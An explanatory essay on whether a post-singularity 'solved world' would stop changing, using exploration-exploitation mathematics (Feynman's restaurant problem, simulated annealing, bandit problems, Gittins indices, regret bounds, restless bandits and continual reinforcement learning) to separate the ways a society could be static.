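# Whether a post-singularity paradise would be static: exploration and exploitation in optimised societies

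## What would it mean for a perfected society to be static?

A post-singularity society is one in which machine intelligence has far surpassed human intelligence and solved most practical problems. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the word "singularity" for the point at which technology produces minds greater than ours and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He drew on the statistician I. J. Good's argument that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still.

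Vinge thought the aftermath of the singularity might be very bad for people, but those who ask whether a post-singularity paradise would be static suppose that it went well. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls the result a "solved world" and describes life in it as "post-instrumental", meaning that no practical purpose depends on human effort any more. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes it as a society beyond work and scarcity. It would be at or near technological maturity, the condition of having nearly every capability that physics allows. Even so, some wishes would go unmet. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world, which only one of them can have, however rich they become.

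Vinge wrote that if the singularity never came, because computer hardware levelled off and no machine ever "woke up", people would probably see a golden age, and it would also be an end of progress. The dispute here is whether a golden age after the singularity would also be an end of progress.

### Exploration and exploitation

Much of the argument uses terms from the mathematics of search. Choosing restaurants illustrates them. Suppose a visitor will eat out in a town for 28 nights and knows none of its restaurants. Each night after the first, the visitor can try somewhere new or return to the best place so far. Trying somewhere new is exploration, which means trying options of uncertain worth to learn which are better. Returning is exploitation, which here means using the best option known so far, not mistreating anyone.

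The objective is what the visitor is trying to maximise, which here is the total enjoyment of 28 dinners. The global optimum is the restaurant in the town that scores highest on the objective. A visitor who only compares the current favourite with the places next door may never find it. They could settle on the best restaurant on one street when there is a better one across the river. The restaurant they settle on is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than the nearby alternatives but worse than something further away.

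A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The physicist Richard Feynman worked out the best policy for a version of this problem over lunch in the 1970s, but he left only handwritten notes, which nobody could interpret for decades. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) deciphered the notes and proved that Feynman was right in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*. In his version, each restaurant has a fixed value between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and the diner learns a restaurant's value on the first visit.

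The last night is the easy case. A new restaurant is worth 0.5 on average, so the diner should go back to the favourite if it is worth more than 0.5. With two nights left the bar is higher, about 0.59, because a good find tonight is one the diner can return to tomorrow. In general, with n nights left, the diner should keep trying new places until the best so far is worth more than

√n / (√n + 1)

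and should then eat there every remaining night. With 27 nights left the threshold is about 0.84, and with seven left it is about 0.73. The threshold only ever falls, and the favourite never gets worse, so a diner who has stopped exploring has no reason to start again.

A diner can have good reason to stop exploring before finding the best restaurant. Someone who finds a place worth 0.85 on the first night should eat there for the whole stay, even though roughly 15 per cent of the restaurants in town are better, because searching for one of them would probably lose more in mediocre dinners than it would gain. A longer stay raises the threshold for settling (to 0.99 with 10,000 nights left), but the diner may still settle for less than the best. A society might stop exploring for the same reason, and to an outside observer it could look exactly like one that had found the global optimum.

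People behave in a broadly similar way. When Christian and colleagues gave the problem to 2,520 participants, the threshold at which people settled fell linearly with the proportion of nights remaining, and their scores came close to the best possible. However, they explored more in the first few nights than a linear decline would predict.

The diner's behaviour changes over the stay, from trying places to returning to one, but the policy stays the same. A fixed policy can even produce change that never ends. A diner who always follows the rule "eat wherever the fish is freshest today" might go to a different restaurant every evening. Christian and colleagues also acknowledge that, unlike in their version, real restaurants get better and worse, and real diners get tired of a dish or simply like novelty. Any of these may give the diner a good reason to move on from a favourite.

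### Five things that can stop changing

Calling a society "static" is vague unless we specify what has stopped changing. It could be at least five things. The first is the society's physical state, meaning the arrangement of its bodies, buildings, machines and other matter. The second is its rules and institutions, including laws, offices, customs and ways of making decisions together. The third is its values, which philosophers divide into terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, and instrumental values, which people hold because they lead to something else. The fourth is its stock of knowledge, meaning whatever anyone in the society knows or has on record. The fifth is its inhabitants' experience, or what it is like to live there from day to day.

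If the physical state stopped completely, everything else would presumably stop too, since nobody can think, vote, learn or feel anything while every particle stays put. Hardly anyone who talks about a static paradise means this. The physical state could keep changing, though, after any of the other four had stopped, and some of those four could stop while others continued.

The yacht owners' values stay fixed while the physical world changes. Bostrom extends the example in his Clearer Thinking interview, where one owner has a 200-metre yacht, a rival builds one of 210 metres, and the first adds another 20 metres to his. Neither man's goal changes, but their competition changes the harbour every year.

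People's experiences can vary while their institutions stay the same. Bostrom also suggests in the interview that people in a solved world could set themselves goals and limit how they may reach them, as golfers do when they agree to move the ball only with a club. The rules of golf could stay the same for a million years without any two rounds being alike. He adds traditions that count as continued only if people take part in them personally, and relationships in which one person wants something that only a particular friend can do. None of these depends on new laws or technology.

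*The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), a brain engineer's essay in MIT Technology Review, gives a bleaker example of the same split. In mathematics, a fixed point is a value that a function leaves unchanged, so that f(x) = x. Applying the function repeatedly to nearby values often moves them towards it. By analogy, the essay defines a "societal fixed point" as a state of society that keeps reinforcing itself, such as a population plugged into the internet watching videos for ever. That society is static in an obvious sense, but its members could still be watching something different every night.

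A society's knowledge can be static while its members' experience is not, or the reverse. Even in a society with nothing left to discover, everything would be new to any children. Conversely, machines might go on proving theorems that no inhabitant ever read, adding to the society's knowledge without changing anyone's daily life.

Whether a society has changed sometimes depends on how closely one looks. In *A Modern Utopia*, Wells (1905) contrasted static utopias with the "kinetic" kind he preferred, and gave his imaginary planet one common language that he expected every speaker to keep altering slightly. A historian of institutions could correctly report that the planet has had a single world language throughout, while a linguist could correctly report that nobody can read the old books without help. A claim that the institutions of a paradise would never change should therefore specify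 the level of detail at which they would stay the same.

Sameness between people is different from sameness over time. The online essay *Utopic Nightmares* describes a society that gives every child the best possible genes and upbringing, and concludes that everyone would come out the same. (One reader objects that people may be happier among friends who are not copies of themselves.) Identical people could still change together over the centuries, while a very diverse population could keep exactly the same mixture of types forever.

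### One state, a cycle, or endless variation

People also use "static" for three different patterns over time. The simplest is a single state that doesn't change in whatever respect is under discussion. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, and a diner who goes to the same restaurant every night is an example.

A repeating cycle involves change but always returns to where it began. The diner might have seven favourites, one for each day of the week. A society might have a calendar of festivals that makes each day different from the last but repeats every year. The older utopias, as Wells describes them, also fit this pattern. People are born, grow old and die, but one happy generation gives way to "entirely similar generations", so the cycle is about as long as a human life.

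Endless variation of one kind never repeats exactly, but it never produces anything of a new kind either. A noodle shop could serve a new combination of toppings every night and never serve anything except noodles. The digits of pi are a purer example. They never settle into a repeating block, but a single procedure can calculate as many of them as anyone likes.

The readers who discuss *Utopic Nightmares* disagree partly because they have different patterns in mind. One says that living in a steady state, or in a finitely repeating set of states, would be morally equivalent to death, since creativity is among his terminal values. He proposes mathematics as a way out because it has infinitely many problems. Another reader replies that an infinite supply may not help much if working through it is no more exciting than finding the next digit of pi. He answers that no single procedure settles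 all mathematical questions, as one does for the digits of pi, so people would have to keep finding new ideas. Their argument has now moved from repetition to whether variation is enough or a good future also needs deeper novelty.

That difference affects which societies a person has grounds to complain about. Someone who dislikes repetition can object to the single state and the cycle but not to the noodle shop, while someone who wants new kinds of thing can object to all three. The classification also depends on the level of description, as it did with the language of Wells's planet. The video watchers are in one unchanging state if described as "watching videos", but in endless variation if the description lists the videos. Someone who visited the festival society only on New Year's Day would find it in the same state every time.

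Some people argue that a society which had found the best way to live would stop exploring and changing, because it would lose something by any departure from that way of life. Others reply that a stable society can still contain discovery, curiosity and growth, or that change can be part of what the society aims at. These views are often compatible, because a society can be static in one respect and changing in another. For example, its constitution might never be amended while its composers keep writing new music. The answer may differ for the society's physical state, institutions, values, knowledge and experience, and an argument about one of these may not apply to the others.

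## Why would optimisation make a society static?

The argument that a perfected society would stop changing has five steps:

1. The society reaches the global optimum of its objective, so it lives in the way that scores highest of all possible ways.
2. Any departure from that way of living scores lower.
3. Exploration is a departure, because it means trying something else.
4. So the society, which wants the highest score, stops exploring.
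5. Without exploration nothing new happens, so the society is static.

The starting point matches one common definition of utopia. In a lecture on the Tanner Lectures (2024) website, the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski proposed reserving the word for beliefs in an unsurpassable condition, "where there is nothing to correct any more", and excluding plans that would merely improve some aspect of life. A utopia in this sense can't improve, by definition. The rest of the argument is meant to show that it therefore can't change.

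### Two statements of the argument

*Utopic Nightmares* applies this reasoning to people and concludes that the best genes and upbringing would make everyone the same. It imagines a civilisation with almost complete control over bodies and surroundings. Such a civilisation would want to spare every child disease and injury, and would then see no reason not to give every child the best possible body. Because it could detect even tiny genetic advantages, fairness would lead it to a single ideal template. Fairness would also lead it to give every child the same ideal upbringing, since a child who got less than the best care would be worse off through no fault of their own. The essayist admits to having felt some horror at this sameness, but adds that declining to control nature, once we could, might look like a great evil given the happiness people would miss.

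The essay is about sameness between people, but its reasoning also applies to sameness over time. If there is one best upbringing, every later generation should have it too.

Several readers denied that the best society would consist of copies of the best person. One argued that people may want friends unlike themselves, so a mixture of types could be happier than any one type alone. The essayist answered that this preference may be peculiar to humans, and that if happiness is the aim, a society could produce it directly. Another reply appealed to theories of consciousness on which two copies of a mind matter no more, morally, than one. On such a theory, a society with limited resources would waste them on duplicates and would do better to create some harmless variation.

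Another argument for variety was resilience. If everyone had the same weaknesses, one pathogen might threaten them all, and a society that had designed away its variety might be unable to maintain its perfection once something went wrong. The essayist accepted this as a reason not to try to create such a society soon, but doubted that it would still apply to people who understood their environment well enough not to fear outside threats. That seems right as far as it goes, because the resilience argument depends on unforeseen dangers. The arguments about friendship and duplicate minds would hold even in perfect safety. But none of these arguments shows that the society would keep changing, since it could settle on the best mixture of people and reproduce it for ever.

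In a 2009 essay on fixed points in MIT Technology Review, the brain engineer Ed Boyden described how problems with motivation could make a society static, even if nobody had found the best way to live. A very intelligent machine might work out that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games instead. People can also become motivated to pursue substitutes that only simulate their original goals, as in drug addiction. A civilisation that kept inventing more absorbing entertainment might therefore have less and less effect on the world, which Boyden described as the opposite of a singularity. He wanted people to work out design rules for technologies that would motivate them towards some high goal, or at least away from self-reinforcing societal fixed points such as being absorbed in watching videos.

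The self-reinforcing part of the analogy matters because some fixed points attract nearby values and others repel them. The function "halve the number and add 1" has a fixed point at 2, because half of 2, plus 1, is 2. Starting from 10 and applying the function repeatedly gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, approaching 2. The function "double the number and subtract 2" also has a fixed point at 2, but starting from 2.1 gives 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.6, moving further away each time. Boyden's video watchers are like the numbers in the halving example, because they drift back to their screens if something disturbs them.

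A state can reinforce itself without being good, as the video watchers show. The best state could also be a fixed point of the doubling type, where a society would stay if it were exactly there but would move away after the slightest disturbance. Staying at such an optimum would take constant correction. Boyden's argument and the argument from optimisation are therefore separate arguments for a static society, and either could succeed even if the other failed.

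### Mistaking a local optimum for the best

A society that has stopped at a local optimum might believe it had reached the global one. *Parable of the Hill Climber*, an illustrated web essay, explains the problem through a simple search method called hill climbing. The climber looks at the nearby points, moves to the highest and repeats. Eventually every nearby point is lower, and the climber stops, even if a higher peak exists elsewhere.

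Suppose a society can be organised in six ways, arranged in a row with scores of 3, 5, 4, 2, 6 and 9, and can only move to a neighbouring one. A hill climber, which moves only when its score improves, starts at the left, goes from 3 to 5 and stops, because the neighbours of 5 score 3 and 4. To reach 9, it would first have to pass through 4 and 2. Every small reform from 5 would make things worse, so the society's members might reasonably conclude that no better way of organising it exists.

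One remedy is to restart the search from many different places. *Thinking about simulated annealing*, a programmer's notes on search methods, describes picking a random point, climbing until no neighbour is better, and repeating this while remembering the best point found so far. A civilisation with many separate communities could do something similar, with each developing from a different starting point.

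The notes judge another method, simulated annealing, to be much more widely applicable. It takes its name from the practice of heating metal and cooling it slowly. The search considers a random neighbour at each step. If the neighbour is better, the search moves there. If it is worse by an amount d, the search still moves there with probability

e^(−d/T)

where e is about 2.718 and T is a number called the temperature. The temperature starts high, so that the search accepts many losses, and then gradually falls. In the row of six, the society at 5 has to accept a loss of 1 and then a loss of 2. When T is 2, the chance of accepting both moves if they come up is about 22 per cent. When T is 0.2, it is about 3 in 10 million. The early wandering gives the search a chance to cross the valley, and the later caution stops it from leaving the high ground once it is there.

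*Against Against Boredom*, an online reply to *Utopic Nightmares*, suggests that boredom does for people what these deliberately "wrong" moves do for the search, because discomfort with an unchanging state pushes them off a peak they might otherwise never leave. In the comments below the reply, the *Utopic Nightmares* author answered that a sufficiently advanced society would understand human emotions precisely enough to recognise when it was at a local optimum. Another commenter objected that a society can recognise a local optimum only by moving far enough away from it.

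The objection does not hold for all problems. If we know that a landscape has only one hill, any peak must be the highest point, and nobody has to visit the rest. For example, algebra shows that 10 − (x − 3)² is largest when x is 3, without anyone trying the other values. But it is hard to see how a society could know that the landscape of possible ways of living has only one hill. The examples of friendship and teamwork suggest that it has more than one, because their parts work well in some combinations and badly in others. Changing one part at a time can then make things worse even when changing them all would make things better.

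After *Utopic Nightmares*, its author gave a different answer, that people with complete control over their sensations could skip the search and give themselves the greatest pleasure possible. This works if the objective is only how people feel. If it includes anything else, such as friendship with real people or knowledge of the truth, then increasing pleasure makes the society feel optimal without changing it.

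The society might have reached only a local optimum, which seriously weakens the claim that it has reached the best, but gives only limited support to the idea of a paradise that never stops changing. Simulated annealing improves the search before it settles, but the temperature falls and eventually the search more or less stops. Working out how long an ideal learner should keep searching requires further results about optimal learning.

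### When the best way to live moves

There is more reason to keep searching if the landscape changes. The commenter who objected to the talk of recognising local optima also compared a contented society to the dinosaurs, which did very well until their environment changed. The author replied that *Utopic Nightmares* assumes a future with no such threats left, or only threats nobody could do anything about, and that people could in any case leave the optimising to machines. The commenter thought this assumption so powerful that almost anything would follow from it.

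Even without an asteroid, a society's success might change what is best for it. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, quoted on the website Philosophy Break, describes children who have the freedom and comfort their parents longed for. They face new problems created by the solutions to the old ones, and solving these would create others, "and so on, for ever". On Berlin's view, a society that settled into a rigid ideal state would be badly prepared for new problems.

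Berlin was generalising from human history, and the pattern might not continue at technological maturity, when a society could predict the side effects of its reforms much better than any government has. But his point shows that the first step of the argument is ambiguous. An arrangement might be the best one for today, or the best one to keep permanently once its later effects are counted. Only the second kind would give a society reason to remain static, and it is harder to find.

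### Equally good ways to live

A society at a global optimum could still change without scoring lower if several options tied for first place. One reader of *Utopic Nightmares* asked why the essay assumed that no variation could be harmless. The author thought it unlikely that two different designs for a person would score exactly the same, but conceded that if more than one tied for the best score, many probably would, and people would not need to be identical.

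The likelihood of ties depends on what the objective measures. If it measures happiness to the hundredth decimal place, two quite different lives will almost never tie. But if it measures only whether everyone is healthy, free and well fed, any two kinds of music will tie, because it gives no weight to music. Symmetry can also produce exact ties. In the society of identical people that *Utopic Nightmares* describes, a baker and a sailor could swap lives without changing total happiness, provided the swap itself did not reduce anyone's happiness.

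When two arrangements are equally good, switching between them is permissible, but the tie gives no one a reason to switch. If switching takes any effort, a society that wants the highest score will stay where it is. If it takes no effort, the society's customs might drift for ever, as fashions do, without getting better or worse.

### When the best option is a policy

The best policy is often one under which the state of a society keeps changing, whereas the argument so far has treated the optimum as a state that a society could reach and then stay in. Suppose a farmer's field yields 10 units of wheat if beans grew there the year before, but only 4 if wheat did. Beans yield 8 after wheat and 3 after beans. In the long run, growing wheat every year gives an average of 4, growing beans every year gives 3, and alternating them gives 9, so the optimum is a cycle in which the crop changes every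 year.

The farmer who alternates crops already knows which plan is best, and so has also finished exploring, but the crops keep changing. This contradicts the last step of the argument, unless "new" there means "newly learned".

Crop rotation only repeats itself, but a fixed policy can also produce change that never repeats. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with

4x(1 − x)

and keep applying the same rule to the result. Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.64, then 0.9216, 0.289, 0.822, 0.585, 0.971 and 0.113. The sequence never settles down and never returns exactly to an earlier value, although nobody ever changes the rule and chance plays no part in it.

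Some starting points behave differently. The rule leaves 0.75 unchanged, making it a fixed point, but nearby numbers move away from it. Starting from 0.76, the sequence goes to 0.730, 0.789, 0.666 and 0.890. Starting from 0.5 gives 1, then 0 for ever. A starting number picked at random has probability zero of being one of these exceptions.

Trigonometry explains why. Any x between 0 and 1 equals sin²(πθ) for some θ between 0 and 1, and putting this into the rule gives sin²(2πθ), so each application of the rule doubles θ. Doubling a number written in binary moves all its digits one place to the left, so the sequence can only start repeating if the digits of θ do. This happens only when θ is a fraction of two whole numbers, and almost all numbers, including the θ that corresponds to 0.2, are not.

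The same explanation suggests that the variation need not be valuable. The digits of the starting number already contain all of it, and the rule only brings them forward one at a time. If x were the share of the harvest that a government handed out each year, people would probably prefer it to stay constant.

Nevertheless, a rule like this can be optimal for some objectives. In *Rationalizing Policy Functions by Dynamic Optimization*, Mitra and Sorger (1999) studied problems in which a planner chooses a new state in every period, for example by deciding how much of an economy's output to invest. They proved that every Lipschitz continuous function, meaning one with a limit on how steep it gets, can be the solution to such a problem, even under the conditions that economists usually assume. The function 4x(1 − x) qualifies because its slope stays between −4 and 4. A planner could therefore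 have nothing left to learn and still do best by following this restless rule for ever.

The theorem constructs an objective to fit a given rule, so it doesn't show whether anyone would want that objective. The tidy conditions also favour stability if the planner is patient. One of them, concavity, implies that an average of several plans is worth at least the average of their values. A planner who weighted every period equally could therefore do at least as well in the long run by holding the state at its average level. Under these conditions, endless fluctuation can beat a steady state only if the planner gives the near future more weight than the far future, which people who expected their paradise to last for millions of years might not do.

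The farm shows what such stability might look like up close. With two fields, the farmer can grow wheat in one and beans in the other and swap them every year. The farm then produces the same amount of each crop every year, while each field alternates between the two.

### Which steps need further assumptions?

The first step treats the society as having a single objective that everybody pursues, which Bostrom's rival yacht owners, for example, do not have. It also needs the optimum to stay where it is as circumstances change. Even then, the society won't stop exploring merely because it has reached the optimum. It also has to know that it has, or at least be confident enough that further searching isn't worth the cost. (The diner in Feynman's problem stops for that reason, often without having found the best restaurant.)

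The claim that any departure scores lower holds only if the optimum is unique. If several ways of life tie for best, it follows at most that a society has nothing to gain by changing. The claim that exploration is a departure assumes that the best way of life doesn't already include exploration. Someone who thinks a good life includes curiosity, or whose objective rewards novelty directly, will reject it. The claim also assumes that a society has to give something up to explore. A society that could test new ways of living in a few volunteer communities, or just by thinking about them, might keep exploring while nearly everyone carried on as before.

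The last step, from the end of exploration to the end of all change, needs the most extra assumptions. It requires that the best option is a single state and that the society can stay in it. If the best option is instead a policy, institutions and values could stay fixed while the physical world and people's experiences kept changing. The step is easier to defend if "new" means only "newly learned", but then it shows at most that the society's knowledge has stopped growing. Even that is doubtful, because exploration in this argument means finding out which way of living is best. People who had settled that question might still not know whether there is an odd perfect number, and could keep trying to find out.

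## Does an ideal learner ever stop exploring?

The visitor in Feynman's restaurant problem had two advantages that a society looking for the best way to live would lack. One dinner showed exactly how good a restaurant was, and the visitor knew which night would be the last. A society might try a new kind of schooling, get poor results for ten years, and still not know whether the idea was bad or the pupils were unlucky. It would also have no final date to plan around.

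### The multi-armed bandit problem

Mathematicians call choices of this kind multi-armed bandit problems. Lai and Robbins (1985) explain in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* that an ordinary slot machine is called a one-armed bandit because, over time, it takes people's money as well as a human bandit would. A multi-armed bandit is an imaginary slot machine with several arms, each paying out at random at its own rate. The player doesn't know the rates and wants to win as much as possible, so each pull is a choice between exploiting the arm that has paid best so far and exploring another.

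Lai and Robbins thought clinical trials were a worthier example. A doctor has several treatments of unknown effectiveness and a long line of patients. A patient who gets the less promising treatment may do worse, but the doctor learns something that could help later patients. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, quote the mathematician Peter Whittle's view that bandit problems capture a conflict in everything people do, "information versus immediate payoff". For a society, the arms are ways of living and the payouts are how well life goes under each.

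### How patience affects exploration

The value of exploring depends on how much the learner cares about later benefits. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit next period is worth relative to the same benefit now. If γ is 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90 per cent as much as one now, and a benefit ten periods away is worth about 35 per cent as much. A benefit of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case.

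Suppose a society has a familiar activity that pays 0.6 in every period. It also knows of an untried activity that would pay 1 in every period with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, and one trial would settle which. Staying with the familiar activity is worth 0.6/(1 − γ). Trying the new one gives a 0.3 chance of 1 for ever, and a 0.7 chance of getting nothing this period and 0.6 in every later period. Altogether the trial is worth

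(0.3 + 0.42γ) / (1 − γ)

so the society should try the new activity only if 0.3 + 0.42γ is more than 0.6, which means that γ has to exceed about 0.71.

The trial lowers the average payoff by 0.3 in the period when it takes place, because the new activity has an expected payoff of 0.3 instead of 0.6. It also offers a 30 per cent chance of an extra 0.4 in each later period, an average gain of 0.12 per period. A patient society will accept the one-time loss for that gain, then stop exploring whatever the result, because one trial leaves it nothing more to find out. An impatient society will never explore at all.

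Whether a society is patient enough to explore depends on how long a trial takes. Suppose its discount factor is 0.99 per year. If people needed a century to see whether a new way of life worked, the discount factor per trial would be 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and the society should not try it. With these payoffs, it should reject any trial that takes longer than about 33 years.

The statistician John Gittins found a way to compare many options at once. The Gittins index of an option is the guaranteed payment per period that would make a learner indifferent between taking that payment for ever and trying the option first, with the freedom to fall back on the payment later. For the untried activity, a guaranteed payment λ has to satisfy λ = 0.3 + 0.7γλ, so the index is

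0.3 / (1 − 0.7γ)

The index is 0.46 when γ is 0.5, 0.81 when γ is 0.9 and 0.98 when γ is 0.99. A learner who cared only about the present would value the activity at its average payoff of 0.3. The rest of the index is the value of what the trial might reveal.

If the options are independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others, the best policy is always to choose the option with the highest index. The learner can calculate each option's index without looking at the others, which makes a large problem much easier. For bandits that either pay or don't, *Gittins Allocation Indices* describes published tables that give an option's index based on how often the learner has chosen it and how often it has paid. The method works only for learners who discount the future.

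More untried options prolong the search without making it endless. If the society had a long list of activities like the untried one and a discount factor of 0.9, it should try them one after another until one succeeded, which would take 3.3 trials on average. It would then have an activity that yields 1, the maximum, and no reason to try the rest.

### Settling for the worse option

An optimal learner can stop exploring and be wrong. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a shopkeeper who chooses among a finite number of prices without knowing how customers will respond. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) reports his finding that a shopkeeper who follows the best possible policy, while discounting the future, is not in general certain to learn the truth eventually.

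A variation on the two activities shows how this happens. The familiar activity still yields 0.6 in every period, but the new one now yields either 1 or 0. It yields 1 in 80 per cent of periods if it is good and in 20 per cent if it is bad. The society thinks it equally likely to be good or bad, and has a discount factor of 0.8.

The new activity has an expected payoff of 0.5, so trying it once means an expected loss of 0.1 in that period. The trial is worthwhile because a success would raise the chance that the activity is good to 80 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.68. A failure would lower the chance to 20 per cent and the expected payoff to 0.32. Another trial would then mean an expected loss of 0.28, and even if it showed for certain whether the activity is good, the information would be worth only 0.16. There would be a 20 per cent chance of gaining 0.2 in every later period, and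 all the later periods together count four times as much as the present one. The society should therefore abandon the activity as soon as failures outnumber successes.

If the new activity is in fact good, the chance that failures outnumber successes at some point is 0.2/0.8, or one in four. So a quarter of societies in this position would abandon the better activity for ever without any mistake in reasoning, and they would have no reason to return to it. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) explain why for a similar case in *Exploration Unbound*. When payoffs have an upper limit, an optimal learner can base each choice on what it currently knows. Repeating a choice whose result it already knows teaches it nothing, so it faces the same decision the next day and makes the same choice.

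Economists have found the same problem in much more general settings. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved that under broad conditions an optimal learner's beliefs eventually settle, though not necessarily on the truth. The problem remains even with infinitely many options. According to *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms*, Banks and Sundaram showed in 1992 that whenever an optimal discounting learner chooses an option, there is some chance that the learner will keep choosing it forever.

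A learner can even gather data for ever and learn nothing from it. Harrison and colleagues describe a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. On one, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p, and on the other it is 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 if the first curve is correct and about 1.33 if the second is, and in each case it brings in more than 0.53 per customer on average. At a price of 1, where the curves cross, average takings are only 0.5, and because the chance of a sale is one half on both curves, the seller can't learn from sales at that price which curve is correct.

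Suppose the seller thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first and wants to earn as much as possible from the next customer. The best price is then exactly 1. At that price, a sale is equally likely under both curves, so the result doesn't change the seller's opinion and the next customer sees the same price. This seller considers only the next customer, but Harrison and colleagues add that, as Andrew McLennan showed in 1984, a seller who takes the future into account can also get stuck at such a price for some pairs of demand curves. A society could get stuck in the same way if its way of life happened to produce the same results whichever theory of human flourishing was true, because even a million years of excellent statistics on those results wouldn't show which theory was right.

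These errors tend to be underestimates. Learners who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their mistake, whereas those who underrate it avoid it and never find out. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if learners merely choose an option less often when they think it inferior. The residents of a long-settled paradise might therefore underrate the ways of life they had rejected, including any that they still tried occasionally.

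### Counting every period equally

Discounting allows these learners to stop too soon, because they care little about losses a mistake would cause in the distant future. Some philosophers think a society should not discount at all, because people's lives matter just as much if they live later. A learner who counts every period equally has far more to lose by settling on the wrong option, and should never stop exploring completely.

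Lai and Robbins measured a learner's performance by regret, the average shortfall compared with someone who knew the best arm from the start and always pulled it. They considered learning rules that do well whatever the true success rates are, and proved a limit on how little exploration such a rule can get away with. If the better of two options succeeds with probability p and the worse one with probability q, then over a large number of periods T the learner has to try the worse option at least about

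ln T / [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

times on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. They also constructed rules that achieve this limit in the long run.

The expression in square brackets measures how much each trial helps tell the two options apart. When p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, it is about 0.0204, so the learner has to try the worse option about 49 ln T times, or about 680 times in a million periods and 1,000 in a billion. These figures are approximate, because the theorem describes what happens as T grows without limit.

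The logarithm appears because a learner needs to be more certain when a mistake would last longer. Suppose the option that looks worse is actually slightly better. The chance that it would have done this badly falls by about 2 per cent with each trial. A learner with T periods ahead could lose an amount proportional to T by wrongly abandoning it, so the learner must reduce the chance of that mistake to roughly 1 in T. Multiplying T by ten adds only about 113 trials.

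The learner therefore never stops exploring, but explores less and less often. If each period is a day, after 2,700 years the society would try the worse option for one day roughly every 56 years. After 2.7 million years it would do so roughly every 56,000 years, so a visitor who stayed for a lifetime would probably see no exploration.

Exploration lasts longer when the options are close. If the better option succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 per cent, the learner would need to try the worse one about 27 times in a million periods. If the success rates were 51 and 50 per cent, it would need about 69,000 tries. A society that had already eliminated the obviously bad ways of living might therefore spend much longer comparing the good ones, though it would lose little each time it tried a slightly worse one.

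A learner who already knows what the best option can achieve doesn't face this limit. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied a learner with two options who knows both average payoffs but not which option has which. They found a simple rule whose total regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the averages. If the difference is 0.1, the learner loses no more than about 160 in total, even over infinitely many periods. So a society that knew how good the best possible life was could recognise that life when it found it, and would have much less reason to keep checking the alternatives. It is hard to see how a society could know this before finding such a life, except perhaps by deriving it from a complete theory of what makes lives go well.

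### When the options change

All of these results assume that a good option stays good and a bad one stays bad. In the 1980s Whittle introduced restless bandits, whose arms can change even while nobody is pulling them. New technology, a different climate or a change in what people enjoy might make a rejected way of living worth trying again.

The example of a new activity that yields either 1 or 0 for ever can be adapted to let the activity change. Suppose that in each period there is a 1 per cent chance that it is reset, after which it yields 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, as before. The familiar activity still yields 0.6. Trying the new activity again immediately after a failure makes no sense, because it has probably not changed, but the chance that it has become good rises gradually towards 30 per cent. A society that counts all periods equally does best by trying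 it again about 34 periods after each failure and staying with it for as long as it yields 1. The society then averages about 0.69 per period, compared with 0.6 if it never explored.

Unlike the Lai and Robbins learner, this society should keep exploring at the same rate for ever. Slower change would make exploration rarer, but less than proportionally. If resets were a hundred times less frequent, the best waiting time after a failure would be only about ten times longer, around 320 periods.

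Very fast change has the opposite effect. If the chance of a reset in each period were more than about 29 per cent, the society should never try the new activity, because a good result would not last long enough to justify the trial. A possible reset lowers the value of future benefits in the same way as discounting, so the threshold is 1 minus 0.71, where 0.71 is the discount factor needed to justify a trial in the unchanging case.

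Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers have usually thought of learning as finding a solution. An agent learns to play Go, for example, and can then stop learning. Abel and colleagues develop a general theory of continual problems, which they define as problems in which all the best agents keep learning for ever.

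They illustrate this with an agent moving around a grid whose walls and rewards can change. The grid has ten versions, and at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it switches without warning. They compared two learners that kept a running estimate of how good each action was. One always gave new experience the same weight, while the other gave it less and less until it practically stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the learner that kept learning collected more reward on average.

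Both learners chose an action at random 15 per cent of the time, so they tried things equally readily but differed in how much they learned from experience. A society could make the same mistake as the worse learner if it held festivals of experimental living every year but never changed its opinions in response to what happened at them.

Whether a learner has "stopped" also depends on how one describes its options. Abel and colleagues define learning as switching among a chosen set of basic behaviours, and prove that a problem can be continual relative to one set but not another. *Position* (2026), which argues that reinforcement learning systems should go on learning after deployment, makes the same point about its own examples. The society that retries an activity 34 periods after each failure keeps switching forever if the basic behaviours are "do the familiar activity" and "do the new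 one". But if "retry after 34 periods" counts as a basic behaviour, the society settled on that policy long ago, even though its way of life keeps changing.

The society in the example explores only because that is how to get the highest payoff, so it needs no separate love of novelty. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) proposes that artificial agents can also learn to explore without being rewarded for it, provided that situations recur, the agent can remember them, and it gives weight to rewards far enough in the future. Its experiments remove each condition in turn. In one set, the agent faces a bandit whose payout rates stay fixed for a random number of episodes before new ones replace them, so the agent has time to use what it learns.

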